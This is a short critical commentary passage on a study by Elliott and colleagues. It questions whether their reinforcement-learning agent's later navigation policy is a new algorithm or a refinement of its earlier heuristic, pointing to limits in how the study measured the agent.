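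Elliott and colleagues argue that a later policy can be a different algorithm rather than a refinement of the earlier one. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because the team tracked the agent's behaviour and the complexity of the whole network, not the mechanisms inside. The middle-stage rule might have survived as part of the final policy. Their network also has no memory between moves, and the room is empty, so the agent doesn't need to find routes around obstacles. The experiment is good evidence that training by reward can produce stages, but it doesn't show whether a recurrent planner develops from a local heuristic or replaces it.
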